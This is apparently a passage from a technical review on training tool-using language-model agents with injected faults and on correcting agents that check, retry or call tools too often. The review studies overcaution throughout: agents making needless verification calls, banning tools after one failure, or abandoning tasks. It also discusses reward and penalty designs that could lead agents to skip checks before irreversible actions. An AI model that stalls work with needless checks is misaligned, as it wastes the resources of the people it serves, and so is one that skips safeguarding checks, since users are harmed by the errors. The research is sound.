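The aim is to inject enough faults for an agent to practice recovery without teaching it to expect faults that often. Researchers have tried penalizing tool calls and mixing clean episodes with faulty ones when training language-model agents. Both methods could help, but neither ties what the agent learns to the real fault rate. Some methods from robotics, network planning and simulated driving do, but nobody appears to have tested them on language-model agents.

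### Measuring before randomizing

Roboticists try to measure what they can and randomize only the uncertainty that remains. Lee recommends this for tasks that need speed or precision. The engineer first identifies the robot's important dynamics as accurately as practical, then sets plausible ranges around them that account for any dependencies between parameters. For delay, Lee advises measuring the time from sensor reading to motor response on the real robot and how much it varies, then reproducing both in the simulator.

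A developer of tool-using agents could do the same with logs. If 200 of 10,000 calls to a tool failed visibly, the fault rate is 2%, and sampling error puts the long-run rate between about 1.7% and 2.3%. The training range should be wider than that, because rates change. Datadog's error rate fell from 5% to 2% in a month, so a range of 1% to 6% would be easy to justify, but a fault rate of 40% would not be. If a service's failures cluster in outages, the simulated failures should too.

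Silent faults take more work to measure because someone has to compare the results with the truth. By a standard rule of thumb, a developer who checks 600 randomly chosen results and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.5%.

Wu and colleagues came closest to training a language model with realistic fault rates. Training with visible faults on up to 5% of calls barely changed how often the model succeeded when there were no faults. But they were testing how much instability training could tolerate, and did not base the rates on measurements.

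If measurement is impossible, an algorithm can narrow the randomization ranges. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that started with ranges so wide that they included impossible robots, such as ones with a negative torso size. It shifted training toward conditions in which the policy earned a high reward, and a penalty kept it from settling on a few easy cases. For the one-legged Hopper, the range of torso sizes started at −0.1 to 0.2 and narrowed to about 0 to 0.09, with similar results across seven repetitions.

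This method removes conditions the policy can't handle, which may not be the ones the real robot will never meet. For Hopper, it kept some negative friction values, which are physically impossible. If applied to simulated tool faults, it would favor low fault rates whatever the real rate is, because agents succeed more often when tools work.

### Charging for calls and steps

An agent rewarded only for its final result has no reason to stop checking, however realistic its training is, because an unpenalized check is almost always worth making. Every other method in this section therefore works better when training also penalizes each call.

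In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the reward of 1 for a completed task by an efficiency factor,

max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, steps − 12)).

The first 12 steps carry no penalty, and each further step lowers the reward factor by 0.02, so a task completed in 20 steps earns 0.84. Episodes end after 25 steps, when the factor is still 0.74, so its floor of 0.3 never applies. A second factor penalizes repetition by halving the reward if the agent makes the same call three times and cutting it to zero at four.

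Suppose an uncaught error forfeits the whole reward and a check catches 80% of errors. After the twelfth step, a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%, the same threshold as in the earlier examples. Failed tasks can earn partial credit of up to 0.3, which reduces the loss from an error and can raise the threshold to about 3.6%. Within the first 12 steps, the threshold is zero. The untrained agent averaged 11.9 steps on working tools, so one unnecessary check on a typical task barely reduced its reward.

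However, the training algorithm can penalize extra steps much more heavily than the original reward does. It compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task and divides the differences by their standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts succeed, half in 12 steps and half in 16. Their rewards are 1 and 0.92, but their scaled scores are +1 and −1, the same scores that success and failure get when half of the attempts fail. Once an agent has mastered a task, four extra steps can therefore count as heavily as a failure. This discourages waste, but it could also discourage checks that prevent a rare, serious error.

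Too large a penalty for using tools suppresses useful calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that a moderate penalty improved a language-model agent's performance, while an overly large one reduced its accuracy. The size of the penalty made little difference in the first 25 or so training steps, because the method weakens the penalty while the agent is still inaccurate. In *Bench2Robust*, raising the penalty from 0.02 to 0.1 per step would raise the checking threshold to 12.5%, so the agent would skip checks even if one result in ten were wrong.

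A fixed penalty for each check also does not reflect how serious an error would be. If every failed task earns the same reward, a double payment lowers the agent's reward no more than a wrong stock count. Developers could penalize dangerous errors more heavily or remove the penalty for checks before irreversible actions.

Other studies use different penalties for tool calls. *MATCH* (2026) mentions that an earlier method, OTC-PO, penalizes inefficient calls. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a study of agents that reason about images, describes a penalty only for calls beyond a fixed allowance. The study also tried rewarding tool use. The share of attempts with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, but the gains were marginal. A badly chosen reward can therefore produce needless calls even without injected faults.

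The repetition penalty in *Bench2Robust* can punish sensible retries. It halves the agent's reward for a third attempt after two random timeouts, even though that attempt works unless the tool is blocked. The penalty does not apply to an agent that confirms one fact with three different tools.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues also tried to avoid teaching agents to give up. They did not reward agents for correctly abandoning an impossible task, because that could encourage them to stop too early on possible ones. They also set training to end if the agent kept handing over too many customers.

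A penalty on each call could in principle offset an inflated fault rate, but it would have to be very large. Suppose an agent trains with silent faults on 20% of calls and will be deployed with tools that return them on 0.5%. With a penalty of 0.02, an agent calibrated to the deployment rate would check only results that look at least 5.1 times as likely to come from an error as from a working tool. In training, such a result has a 56% chance of being wrong, so discouraging checks on anything less suspicious takes a penalty of 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.45. Three ordinary calls at that penalty would cancel the whole reward for a task, so the penalty would have to apply only to checks, and the training software would need a way to recognize them.

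### Mixing clean and faulty episodes

If some training episodes have no faults, the agent can learn to tell which kind of episode it is in. Suppose that in faulty episodes 20% of calls have silent faults and none have visible ones, and that a routine check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2.5%. An ideal agent trained only on faulty episodes would never stop checking. If half the episodes are clean, it stops after nine results prove correct. If 80% are clean, it stops after three, and above 87.5% it makes no routine checks at all.

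In NoisyAgent, a method by Chen, Cai and colleagues, the agent makes up to 64 attempts at each task. Like *Bench2Robust*, NoisyAgent mixes clean and faulty attempts at the same task, so the agent can't tell from the user's request whether to expect faults.

The two methods differ in how they score the attempts. *Bench2Robust* compares all 16 attempts at a task with one another, while NoisyAgent scores clean and noisy attempts separately:

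score = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation.

The table shows the scores if six of eight clean attempts and two of eight faulty ones succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Attempt | Scored together | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, succeeded | +1 | +0.58 |
| Clean, failed | −1 | −1.73 |
| Faulty, succeeded | +1 | +1.73 |
| Faulty, failed | −1 | −0.58 |

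Separate scoring removes much of the effect of luck. Failing with broken tools lowers the score only slightly, and succeeding with them raises it a lot.

Combined with a penalty on steps, scoring clean and faulty attempts separately would also make unnecessary checks easier to detect. Suppose all eight clean attempts succeed, but four of them include unnecessary checks and receive a reward of 0.92 instead of 1, while all the faulty attempts receive 0. If clean and faulty attempts are scored together, the efficient attempts get +1.08 and the wasteful ones +0.92, so training reinforces both almost equally. If they are scored separately, the efficient attempts get +1 and the wasteful ones −1. No published study appears to have tested this combination.

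Mixing clean attempts with disturbed ones takes up training time, since the clean attempts provide no practice in recovery. But it seems to be worthwhile, because when Chen, Cai and colleagues disturbed every attempt, almost all the benefit of training disappeared on both clean and noisy tasks.

Mixing noisy and clean attempts reduces the inflated fault rate but doesn't eliminate it. Scoring the two groups separately gives each attempt the same average influence in either group, so if half of the attempts are noisy, they have half of the total influence on training, however rare faults are in reality.

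A two-way split also leaves out the conditions agents are most likely to meet. In *Bench2Robust*, for example, a single timeout is a sign of very unreliable tools. Drawing a new fault rate for each episode from a wide range would let the agent learn that a tool can time out once and otherwise work well. It would also help the agent drop a wrong expectation quickly, as in the earlier comparison of Beta priors. Nobody appears to have trained a language-model agent this way.

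### Reweighting episodes to the real fault rate

Importance sampling removes the inflation mathematically. If training injects faults at rate q, the real rate is p, and k of the n calls in an episode fail independently, the episode gets the weight

(p/q)ᵏ · ((1 − p)/(1 − q))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The table applies this to episodes of ten calls, with a training rate of 40% and a real rate of 1%.

| Faults in the episode | Share of training episodes | Weight of each episode | Share of total weight |
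|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 150 | 90% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.3 | 9% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 0.034 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 21.5% | 0.0005 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 25.1% | 0.000008 | 0.0002% |
| 5 or more | 36.7% | 0.0000001 or less | Almost none |

The few episodes without a fault carry about 90% of the weight, so the agent learns almost nothing from episodes with faults and hardly learns to recover from them. The estimates also become very noisy, because a thousand weighted episodes contain about as much information as seven ordinary ones.

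Reweighting works much better when the fault rate is only mildly inflated. At a training rate of 5%, about 40% of episodes contain a fault, compared with 10% in reality, and a thousand weighted episodes provide about as much information as 720 ordinary ones.

The best training rate depends on how much the rare events affect the outcome, so Frank and colleagues let their algorithm adjust it. In one test, the algorithm estimated the long-run value of a plan for a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where the daily probability of a link failure was about 0.9%. It settled on a simulated rate of 15.5%, about 17 times the real one. Its estimates converged quickly, while those of a standard method stayed noisy for much longer.

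In its simplest form, their method stores an estimate of the future reward from each situation, so each update needs only the weight of the latest step rather than the product of the weights over a whole episode. Frank and colleagues used it to evaluate a fixed plan, and Siew and colleagues later used the same weights in Q-learning, an algorithm that also learns which action to take. The algorithms behind NoisyAgent and *Bench2Robust* score whole attempts instead of keeping such estimates, so the weights would have to cover whole attempts.

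Reweighting also requires the developer to know the real fault rate, and Frank and colleagues assume that rare events don't depend on what the agent does. Rate-limit errors break this assumption, because an agent that makes many calls in a short time can cause them.

### Correcting the odds in a curriculum

An agent needs to respond well to a timeout no matter how rare timeouts are. Designers can therefore put the agent in unusual situations as often as they like during training, as long as what happens next follows the real probabilities. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) based their SAMPLR method on this principle in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

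Jiang and colleagues studied curricula that select the episodes from which an agent can learn the most. For example, a curriculum for a self-driving car might favor icy roads. Since ice is hard to see in advance, the car could learn that ice is common and drive slowly even in fair weather, which they call being "overly-pessimistic".

They show that changing how often a condition occurs in training changes the best action only if the agent is still uncertain about that condition. If the agent can tell from its observations that the road is icy, the share of icy roads in training doesn't affect the best action, as long as training and reality cover the same conditions. This supports the earlier argument that inflating the rate of explicit faults does less harm than inflating the rate of silent ones.

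The simplest correction is to make ice appear as often in training as it does in reality, and let the curriculum control only other features, such as the shape of the track. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. Its drawback is that the car rarely practices on ice.

SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them:

1. The agent drives on a track that the curriculum has chosen.
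2. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact state.
3. SAMPLR redraws the ice on the part of the track that the car has not reached, using the real odds given the ice so far.
4. The agent learns from what its action leads to in the second simulator.

In their driving experiment, the share of icy tiles varied between tracks according to a Beta(1, 15) distribution, averaging about 6%. If six of the first ten tiles are icy, the expected share for the rest of the track rises to 7/26, or 27%. If none are, it falls to 4%. The agent therefore practices on ice and learns to expect more after meeting some, without expecting much at the start of a track.

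Jiang and colleagues first tested how a curriculum can distort an agent's choices. The agent had to pass through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was the right choice in 70% of episodes and gave a reward of 3, while the banana gave 10 when it was right. Always choosing the banana therefore gives an average reward of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. An uncorrected curriculum kept changing how often the apple was right in training, so the better choice kept switching, and the agent trained this way did worst. A corrected curriculum restored the real odds, and its agent learned to choose the banana and completed levels with more rooms.

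The distortion was most harmful when the apple's real probability was close to 77%, where the two fruits are equally good choices. Similarly, a slightly inflated fault rate should change an agent's checking only if the real rate is close to the checking threshold. Larger inflation can change the agent's checking even when the real rate is further from the threshold.

In the driving experiment, the agent could not see black ice, or brake or accelerate on it. The table shows average returns on Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs. The first method drew whole tracks at random with realistic ice.

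| Icy tiles in the test | Random tracks | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR gave the agent more practice on ice than the other methods did. The agent performed much better on icy tracks and just as well as naive grounding under realistic conditions. Similarly, a developer who injects tool faults wants the agent to recover better from faults without performing worse when tools work.

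However, the experiment doesn't show that SAMPLR corrects excess caution. The uncorrected curriculum included less ice than the other methods, probably because the agent could get more reward on dry tracks. Its poor results therefore can't come from the agent expecting too much ice. A fairer test would compare SAMPLR with an uncorrected curriculum that overused ice.

SAMPLR needs known real odds and a simulator that can return to an exact state. A simulated shop could return to an earlier state by restoring a copy of its database, but a live server usually could not. The method would also take much more computation for tool-using agents. Jiang and colleagues could learn from one redrawn step at a time because their algorithm estimated future reward. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a task, the software would have to play out the rest of the task after each redraw.

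For visible faults, a simpler approximation may be enough, though it is untested. The developer could force one fault in an episode, let every later call fail at the real rate, and train only on the decisions made after the fault. The agent would practice recovery often, and it would learn how to act before a fault from separate episodes run at real fault rates.

### Finishing at real fault rates

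Developers could also start training with many faults and finish at the real fault rate. The published schedules for language-model agents do the opposite. *NoisyAgent* adds noise as the agent improves. *Bench2Robust* allows at most two random faults per attempt in its first two phases and at most five in later ones, and its final phase has more impossible tasks than any earlier phase. Both therefore end training in the conditions least like normal use.

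A robot experiment gives some indirect support for ending training near normal conditions. The curriculum that worked best for Okamoto and colleagues gradually restored a disabled leg's strength.

The main risk of making faults rarer in training is that the agent forgets how to recover from them. Lee advises keeping some earlier cases in a curriculum and checking that the final training distribution covers the conditions of use, because a policy can otherwise lose learned behaviors. If 1% of calls fail, tasks take ten calls, and each update uses 256 episodes, as in *Bench2Robust*, about 24 episodes per update contain a fault, or about three for each of nine equally common kinds of fault. If only 0.1% of calls fail, two or three episodes contain any fault.

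Keeping a few heavily faulty episodes in the final phase would reduce this risk. In the mixing example, up to 12.5% of episodes could have silent faults on a fifth of their calls without making routine checks worthwhile. Making one episode in ten faulty would therefore give the agent some practice at recovery without giving it a reason to check every call. The developer could test recovery at the old fault rate before and after the final phase to see whether it had declined.

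The final phase also needs a penalty for each tool call. If the agent's reward depends only on the final result, needless checks on working tools don't lower it, so the agent would keep making them even after training at real fault rates.

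## Correcting an overcautious agent at deployment

A developer who suspects that a finished agent is too cautious can test it on working tools and then change its instructions, the information it has about its tools, the software around it, or the model itself. Most published studies of such corrections tested ways to make agents more skeptical, so there is little direct evidence on making them less skeptical. Moving retries and quick checks into ordinary software is probably the best first step, because it works regardless of the agent's estimate of how reliable its tools are.

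### Diagnosing excess caution

Diagnosing overcaution takes two runs of the agent on the same tasks. In the first, every tool works, and a program counts repeated calls, checks of results that were already correct, abandoned tasks and tokens used. In the second, the tools fail at the rate measured in real use. The counts need a baseline, such as the same model before fault training or a reference solution with no unnecessary calls.

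The number of checks an agent makes after the first is a better measure of overcaution than whether it checks its work at all. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents that work by typing commands, and on average they checked a finished solution in 99.5% of cases.

Some wasted calls have nothing to do with caution, such as those that follow irrelevant leads or split one request into several, both categories in *CARE-PO*. A developer should count these separately from repeated confirmations, using a program where possible, because language models can disagree about how to classify an agent's behavior. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language models that did this had an agreement score of only 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They reached 0.91 when judging whether the final answer was right.

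The timing of unnecessary calls gives some indication of their cause.

| Pattern on working tools | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Checks become rarer as results prove correct | An inflated prior | Better information about the tools |
| Checks stay equally frequent | A fixed habit, or a prior that experience can't correct | Checks in software, or changes to the model |
| The agent looks up the same fact again many steps later | Forgetting | Keeping earlier results in view |
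| The agent gives up after one error | A belief that faults are permanent | Automatic retries |

The second run is needed because a low number of calls can also mean the agent gives up easily. In *Bench2Robust*, the untrained agent averaged 11.9 steps when its tools worked and 10.3 when they often failed, while its success rate fell from about 64% to 20%. The trained agent with memory went from 12.3 steps to 13.4.

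Realistic fault rates produce few faults to study. In a test of 400 tasks with ten calls each, about 73 tasks will contain a visible fault if 2% of calls fail visibly, and only about 20 will contain a silent fault if 0.5% fail silently. A developer can force faults in more of the tasks, score tasks with and without faults separately, and combine the scores, weighting each by how often that kind of task occurs at the realistic rates.

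### Telling the agent how reliable its tools are

The obvious way to correct an agent's wrong prior is to tell it the right one. Yang and colleagues tried this with six models by attaching a reliability label to each search result and instructing the models to consider the label. All the labeled results contained plausible wrong answers.

| Label | Accepted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
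| Low | 70.3% |
| High | 74.9% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.95 | 73.7% |

The labels had some effect on the models, but a source described as 10% reliable should have had far less influence. An overcautious agent needs to become more trusting, and the labels had no measurable effect in that direction. On matched questions, a "High" label raised acceptance by 0.7 percentage points over no label, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. These models already trusted search results a great deal, so an overcautious agent might respond more. Because every labeled result was wrong, the test also couldn't show whether a "High" label prevents needless checks of correct results.

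Other experiments found larger effects. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source. The models followed the source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed a source's wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source's stated accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. The same change raised a Claude model's rate from 2.6% to 20.3% and had little effect on GPT-5.4.

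Even models that respond to a stated accuracy or error rate may not use it correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) reports that a Gemma and a Qwen model moved toward a source's answer even when the prompt said the source was right 0% of the time. They also moved more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. A developer therefore can't assume that telling an agent "0.5% of results are wrong" will make it behave as if 0.5% were wrong.

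Training could give the statement a reliable meaning. Suppose each training episode has its own fault rate p, and w(p) is the share of episodes with that rate. Training then maximizes

J(θ) = Σ w(p) · J(θ, p).

If the prompt states the fault rate p, the agent can learn different behavior for each rate. Its best behavior at 0.5% is the same whether episodes with that rate make up 5% or 50% of training, so the developer can include many high-fault episodes without inflating the agent's prior for faults. For the same reason, the share of icy roads in training doesn't matter to a car that can detect ice. The reward must still penalize unnecessary checks, and low-fault episodes must be common enough for the agent to practice on.

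However, the stated rate should not be exact in every training episode. An agent that has learned to treat the number as certain has no reason to revise it when tools start failing. If training states a typical rate and lets the actual rate vary around it, the agent would learn to start from the stated rate and adjust it with experience.

No published study appears to have trained an agent this way on tool faults. The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who gave models the probabilities of different file formats. This reduced an untrained model's average number of format tests per task from 2.67 to 2.51. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with the probabilities averaged 1.98 tests, compared with 2.13 for the one trained without them.

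They also built a simple game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can open a box to check it, which shrinks the eventual reward, or commit to a guess. An 8-billion-parameter model that knew the probabilities and could reason before acting made the best possible choices in 94% of games, compared with 23% without the probabilities and 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. Stated fault rates may therefore help only agents that reason about them, and the choice is harder to spot in a real task, which involves much more text than this game.

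### Changing the instructions

Before adding instructions, a developer should check whether the prompt already asks for too much caution. Weinberger and Hozez found that coding agents made extra tool calls after the tests had passed when the prompt demanded unusual certainty. A developer can simply delete such a demand.

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions for handling tool results. "Compare" tells the agent to weigh the result against its own knowledge and the task's constraints. "Verify" tells it to make one different follow-up check if the result conflicts with what it knows. "Disclose" tells it to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table gives averages over six models.

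| Instruction | Search: accuracy with correct results | Search: accepted wrong results | Code tool: accepted wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 75.4% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 90.9% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 94.2% | 70.0% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 93.3% | 72.0% | 38.6% |

With the code tool, accuracy on correct results stayed at about 100% under every instruction. In the search test, nearly all the accuracy lost under "compare" came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction was meant to make models think critically about a tool's results, but it probably led this one to skip many searches. In the runs with altered results, Qwen3-30B received a wrong answer from the tool on only 204 of 418 questions, compared with about 378 in a typical run without the instruction. If it skipped a similar share of searches when results were correct and answered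 from memory instead, its accuracy would be about 68%, close to the 71.5% observed.

The reverse instruction, "trust your tools", could overshoot in the same way, and it might also make an agent more willing to accept a user's mistakes. When Shapira and colleagues told models to be less deferential to users, the models also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 across these instructions and models.

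The wording of "verify" suggests a safer instruction for an overcautious agent. It asks for a single check, only when there is a conflict, and requires that the check differ from the original call. A developer could keep those conditions and add that the agent should continue if it sees no conflict, except before payments and other irreversible actions. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces unnecessary checks. The effect could depend on the model, since "verify" lowered GPT-5.4-nano's acceptance of wrong code results by 29 points but did not change Gemma-4-31B's.

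### Estimating reliability during use

A fixed statement about reliability becomes outdated when the tools change. Software around the agent can instead keep counts and put current estimates in the prompt. The memory in *Bench2Robust*, called Bayesian Tool Memory, does this for recovery from errors. For each combination of tool and error type, it stores a Beta distribution with two counts, α for tasks that succeeded after the error and β for tasks that failed. The estimated chance of recovery is

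α / (α + β).

With α = 1 and β = 1, the estimate for a shop's order lookup starts at 50%. If seven of the first ten tasks with a timeout succeed, it rises to 8/12, or 67%. The prompt gives the agent these estimates, a list of alternative tools, and rules about retrying and confirming, without changing the model's weights.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues compared versions of the memory on 1,339 retail tasks with heavily faulty tools. The untrained model succeeded on 23.2% of tasks without the memory. It succeeded on 33.7% when the memory contained the rules, the list of alternatives and uniform starting estimates that never changed. Updating the estimates after every task raised this to 40.8%. Starting with estimates from earlier training runs and updating them in the same way gave 41.6%, so updating during use nearly made up for having no estimates from earlier runs.

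Each update requires the task's outcome, which the benchmark's grader supplied immediately. A real shop may learn weeks later that a refund was wrong, or never learn it. The counts also track how often tasks succeed after an error rather than how often errors occur, so a tool that fails once a year and one that fails every hour could have the same estimate. An agent can therefore use the memory to judge whether persistence tends to work, but not to decide whether a tool is reliable enough to stop checking.

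Failed calls can be counted without judging whether the task succeeded. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) ranks tools partly by whether their recent calls succeeded or ended in an error or timeout. Each new result for a tool multiplies the weight of its older results by 0.95, so the last 20 or so calls count most. In a simulated outage of 30% of the tools that the test requests needed, the system picked an unavailable tool in 2.9% of steps, compared with 19.4% for a version without feedback.

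A permanent ban on any tool that failed once reduced picks of dead tools to 1.9%. The ban is an extreme form of overcaution, but it could do little harm in this test because the failed tools never started working again.

Pooling results across agents would help when a single agent can't collect enough on its own. The agent with the Beta(4, 6) prior needed 151 verified clean results before it could stop routine checks, which is more than most tasks provide. Fifty agents that each check three results from the same tool produce 150. The software could then give new agents the pooled estimate, so they wouldn't have to repeat the checks.

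### Rescaling a fault detector

Some systems use a separate detector to estimate the probability that a result is wrong. If the detector learned from data with too many faults, its estimates are too high, but a simple formula can correct them. Let q be the share of faulty results in the detector's training data and p the real share. Bayes' rule gives

real odds = detector's odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

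*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) give versions of this correction.

Suppose 40% of results were faulty in training but only 0.5% are in deployment. The formula multiplies the detector's odds by about 0.0075. A score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes a 2.9% probability of a fault, and a score of 70% becomes 1.7%. If a check is worthwhile when that probability is above 2.5%, the agent should check only results that score above 77%. If the fault rate in deployment rises to 10%, the developer can lower the cutoff to 13% without retraining anything.

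The formula assumes that faults look the same in training and in use and differ only in frequency. A detector trained on altered numbers may give incomplete data a low score, and rescaling can't fix that. The formula also assumes that the detector's scores are accurate for its training data. Saerens and colleagues describe a way to estimate p from unlabeled results by repeatedly rescaling the scores and averaging them. When faults are very rare, though, a small error in the detector could make the estimate badly wrong.

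A classifier trained on the model's internal activity might serve as such a detector. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of three models just after the code tool returned a number, using only runs in which the model then accepted the number. Given one wrong result and one correct one, the classifiers scored the wrong one higher at least 99% of the time. For Qwen3-30B, about 70% of the examples were wrong results, so the classifier's raw probabilities of error would be far too high for a real code tool, which is wrong less often.

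Applying the formula to a whole policy makes less sense, because a policy's probabilities are for actions and depend on the reward for checking and habits from earlier training as well as on beliefs about faults. If an agent checks with a probability of 99.9%, multiplying the odds by 0.0075 gives 88%, which has no particular connection to the value of a check.

Correcting a separate estimate is a more natural use of deployment data. Ding and colleagues asked a model how confident it was in answering questions from memory, then fitted a curve from its stated confidence to how often it was right. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.03. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a system for analyzing satellite and aerial images, gives a separate verifier the measured reliability of each tool on the current type of task. A single fault rate for each tool can be misleading,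 because a tool may be good at detecting whether an image contains a ship but bad at counting the ships in a crowded harbor.

### Moving retries and checks into software

Software can retry after a timeout without involving the model, so the agent sees far fewer timeouts. This could also prevent unnecessary checks, because training with the fault mixture in *Bench2Robust* gives an ideal agent reason to treat even one timeout as a sign of silent faults, and it can't make that mistake about a timeout it never sees.

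Many models need help with retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on temporary errors, and five of them retried the failed call in at most 37% of cases. Google's agent framework can retry a failed tool call up to three times, but a survey in the same study found no controlled evaluation of such features.

Automatic retries can multiply if the agent isn't told about them. If the software makes four attempts per call and the agent makes four calls, a failing service receives 16 requests. The error message should include the number of attempts the software has already made. Retries are safe only for actions that do no harm when repeated. For other actions, the software should first check whether the action went through, as in the system that Mansoor and colleagues built.

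Developers can also move checks into software, so that they don't depend on the model choosing to run them. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave mathematical agents false tool results. A mandatory check restored their accuracy to 100%. When the check was optional, accuracy stayed at 80% because the agents used it too little. For an overcautious agent, the software could run each worthwhile check once, and the developer could tell the agent not to repeat it.

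The best checks to automate are fast and rarely wrong. Althoubi's full set of command checks took a median of 2.55 milliseconds. Checks that never raised false alarms could block a command, while the less certain ones only warned the agent. Warnings appeared on 7% of valid commands when one ambiguous kind of command option was exempted.

An automatic check can itself be overcautious. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), software drew two independent results for each search and accepted a result only if the two shared at least half of their words. Otherwise, it reported to the agent that there were no results. When 30% of results were corrupted, the software accepted 527 of 1,043, none of them corrupted. Both results in a pair would be clean about 49% of the time (0.7²), so the software rejected nearly every pair with a fault, including many with one correct result. The check slightly improved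 a Qwen model's answers and made a Llama model's answers worse. At a real fault rate of 0.5%, the check would reject only about 1% of searches but still double the number of searches.

For agents that reread the same information, the software could return a stored copy when nothing has changed since the last reading. The agent would still reread, but each repeat would use few resources. This works only if the software can detect when the data has changed.

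### Steering and fine-tuning the model

If the agent still checks too often after all this, the developer can change the model with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal activity as it writes. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) found one direction that controls how often a model calls tools. Subtracting it stopped a model from using a calculator on a problem it could solve without one. The direction also worked on tools that weren't used to find it, and it had little effect on which tool the model picked.

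Reducing tool calls across the board also removes useful ones. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) nearly eliminated tool calls on mathematics problems, where many of them were redundant. On tasks with missing details, the same steering made the models much worse at recovering what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues also warn that steering can suppress necessary calls.

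Yang and colleagues changed how much a model trusted code results by altering its internal activity. They subtracted the model's average activity after correct results from its activity after corrupted ones, then added the difference as the model worked. Adding a small amount lowered Qwen3-30B's acceptance of wrong numbers from 58% to 45% and left its accuracy with correct results at 100%. At four times that strength, accuracy with correct results fell to 10%.

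An overcautious agent would need the opposite treatment. Subtracting a small amount of the direction evidently made Qwen3-30B more trusting, as its acceptance of wrong numbers rose to 86% and its accuracy with wrong results fell from 23% to 3%. The other two models barely became more trusting. The researchers did not measure how any of the three behaved with correct results under this treatment, so there is no evidence yet that steering toward trust would save useful work.

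A developer could also briefly fine-tune the agent on records of real work, which contain faults at realistic rates, though no published test of this for correcting overcaution seems to exist. The simplest method would train the agent to imitate successful runs with few calls, but this would also reward runs that skipped a check and succeeded by luck. If 0.5% of results are wrong, skipping a check looks harmless 99.5% of the time, even before a large payment. The developer would have to exclude high-stakes actions from this selection and add examples of recovery from faults, which normal records rarely contain.

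### When reliable tools start to fail

A correction tuned to normal days can remove the caution an agent needs during an outage. Suppose tools return silent faults on 0.5% of calls for 95% of the time and on 10% for the rest. With the earlier assumptions, in which a check costs 1, catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs 50, the average losses per 1,000 results are:

| Agent | Average loss |
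|---|---|
| Checks everything | 1,098 |
| Never checks | 488 |
| Checks only during bad periods | 338 |

Permanently turning off routine checks is better than leaving them all on, but more than half of the remaining loss then comes from the 5% of the time when conditions are bad. The agent should therefore turn some checks back on when failures appear.

For visible faults, *AnyAct* (2026) describes a suitable rule. It tracks each tool's success over a window of recent calls and does not penalize a tool with little history. Several failures in a row quickly lower the tool's rank, but never below a floor, so the tool can recover once it works again. If three failures in a row trigger this drop, a complete outage triggers it after three calls, and a tool that fails half the time triggers it after 14 calls on average. At a normal fault rate of 2%, the chance that three given calls in a row all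 fail is less than 1 in 100,000.

An outage that returns old or incomplete data may produce no error messages, so the software has to keep checking a random sample of results even when everything seems fine. Checking 2% of them adds a loss of about 16 per 1,000 results on normal days. Four errors in the last 100 checks would be strong evidence of a problem, since the chance of finding that many at the normal rate is below 0.1%. At a silent fault rate of 10%, finding four errors takes about 2,500 results on average. A single agent making 40 calls would finish long before then, so the software has to combine the checks from every agent that uses the tool.
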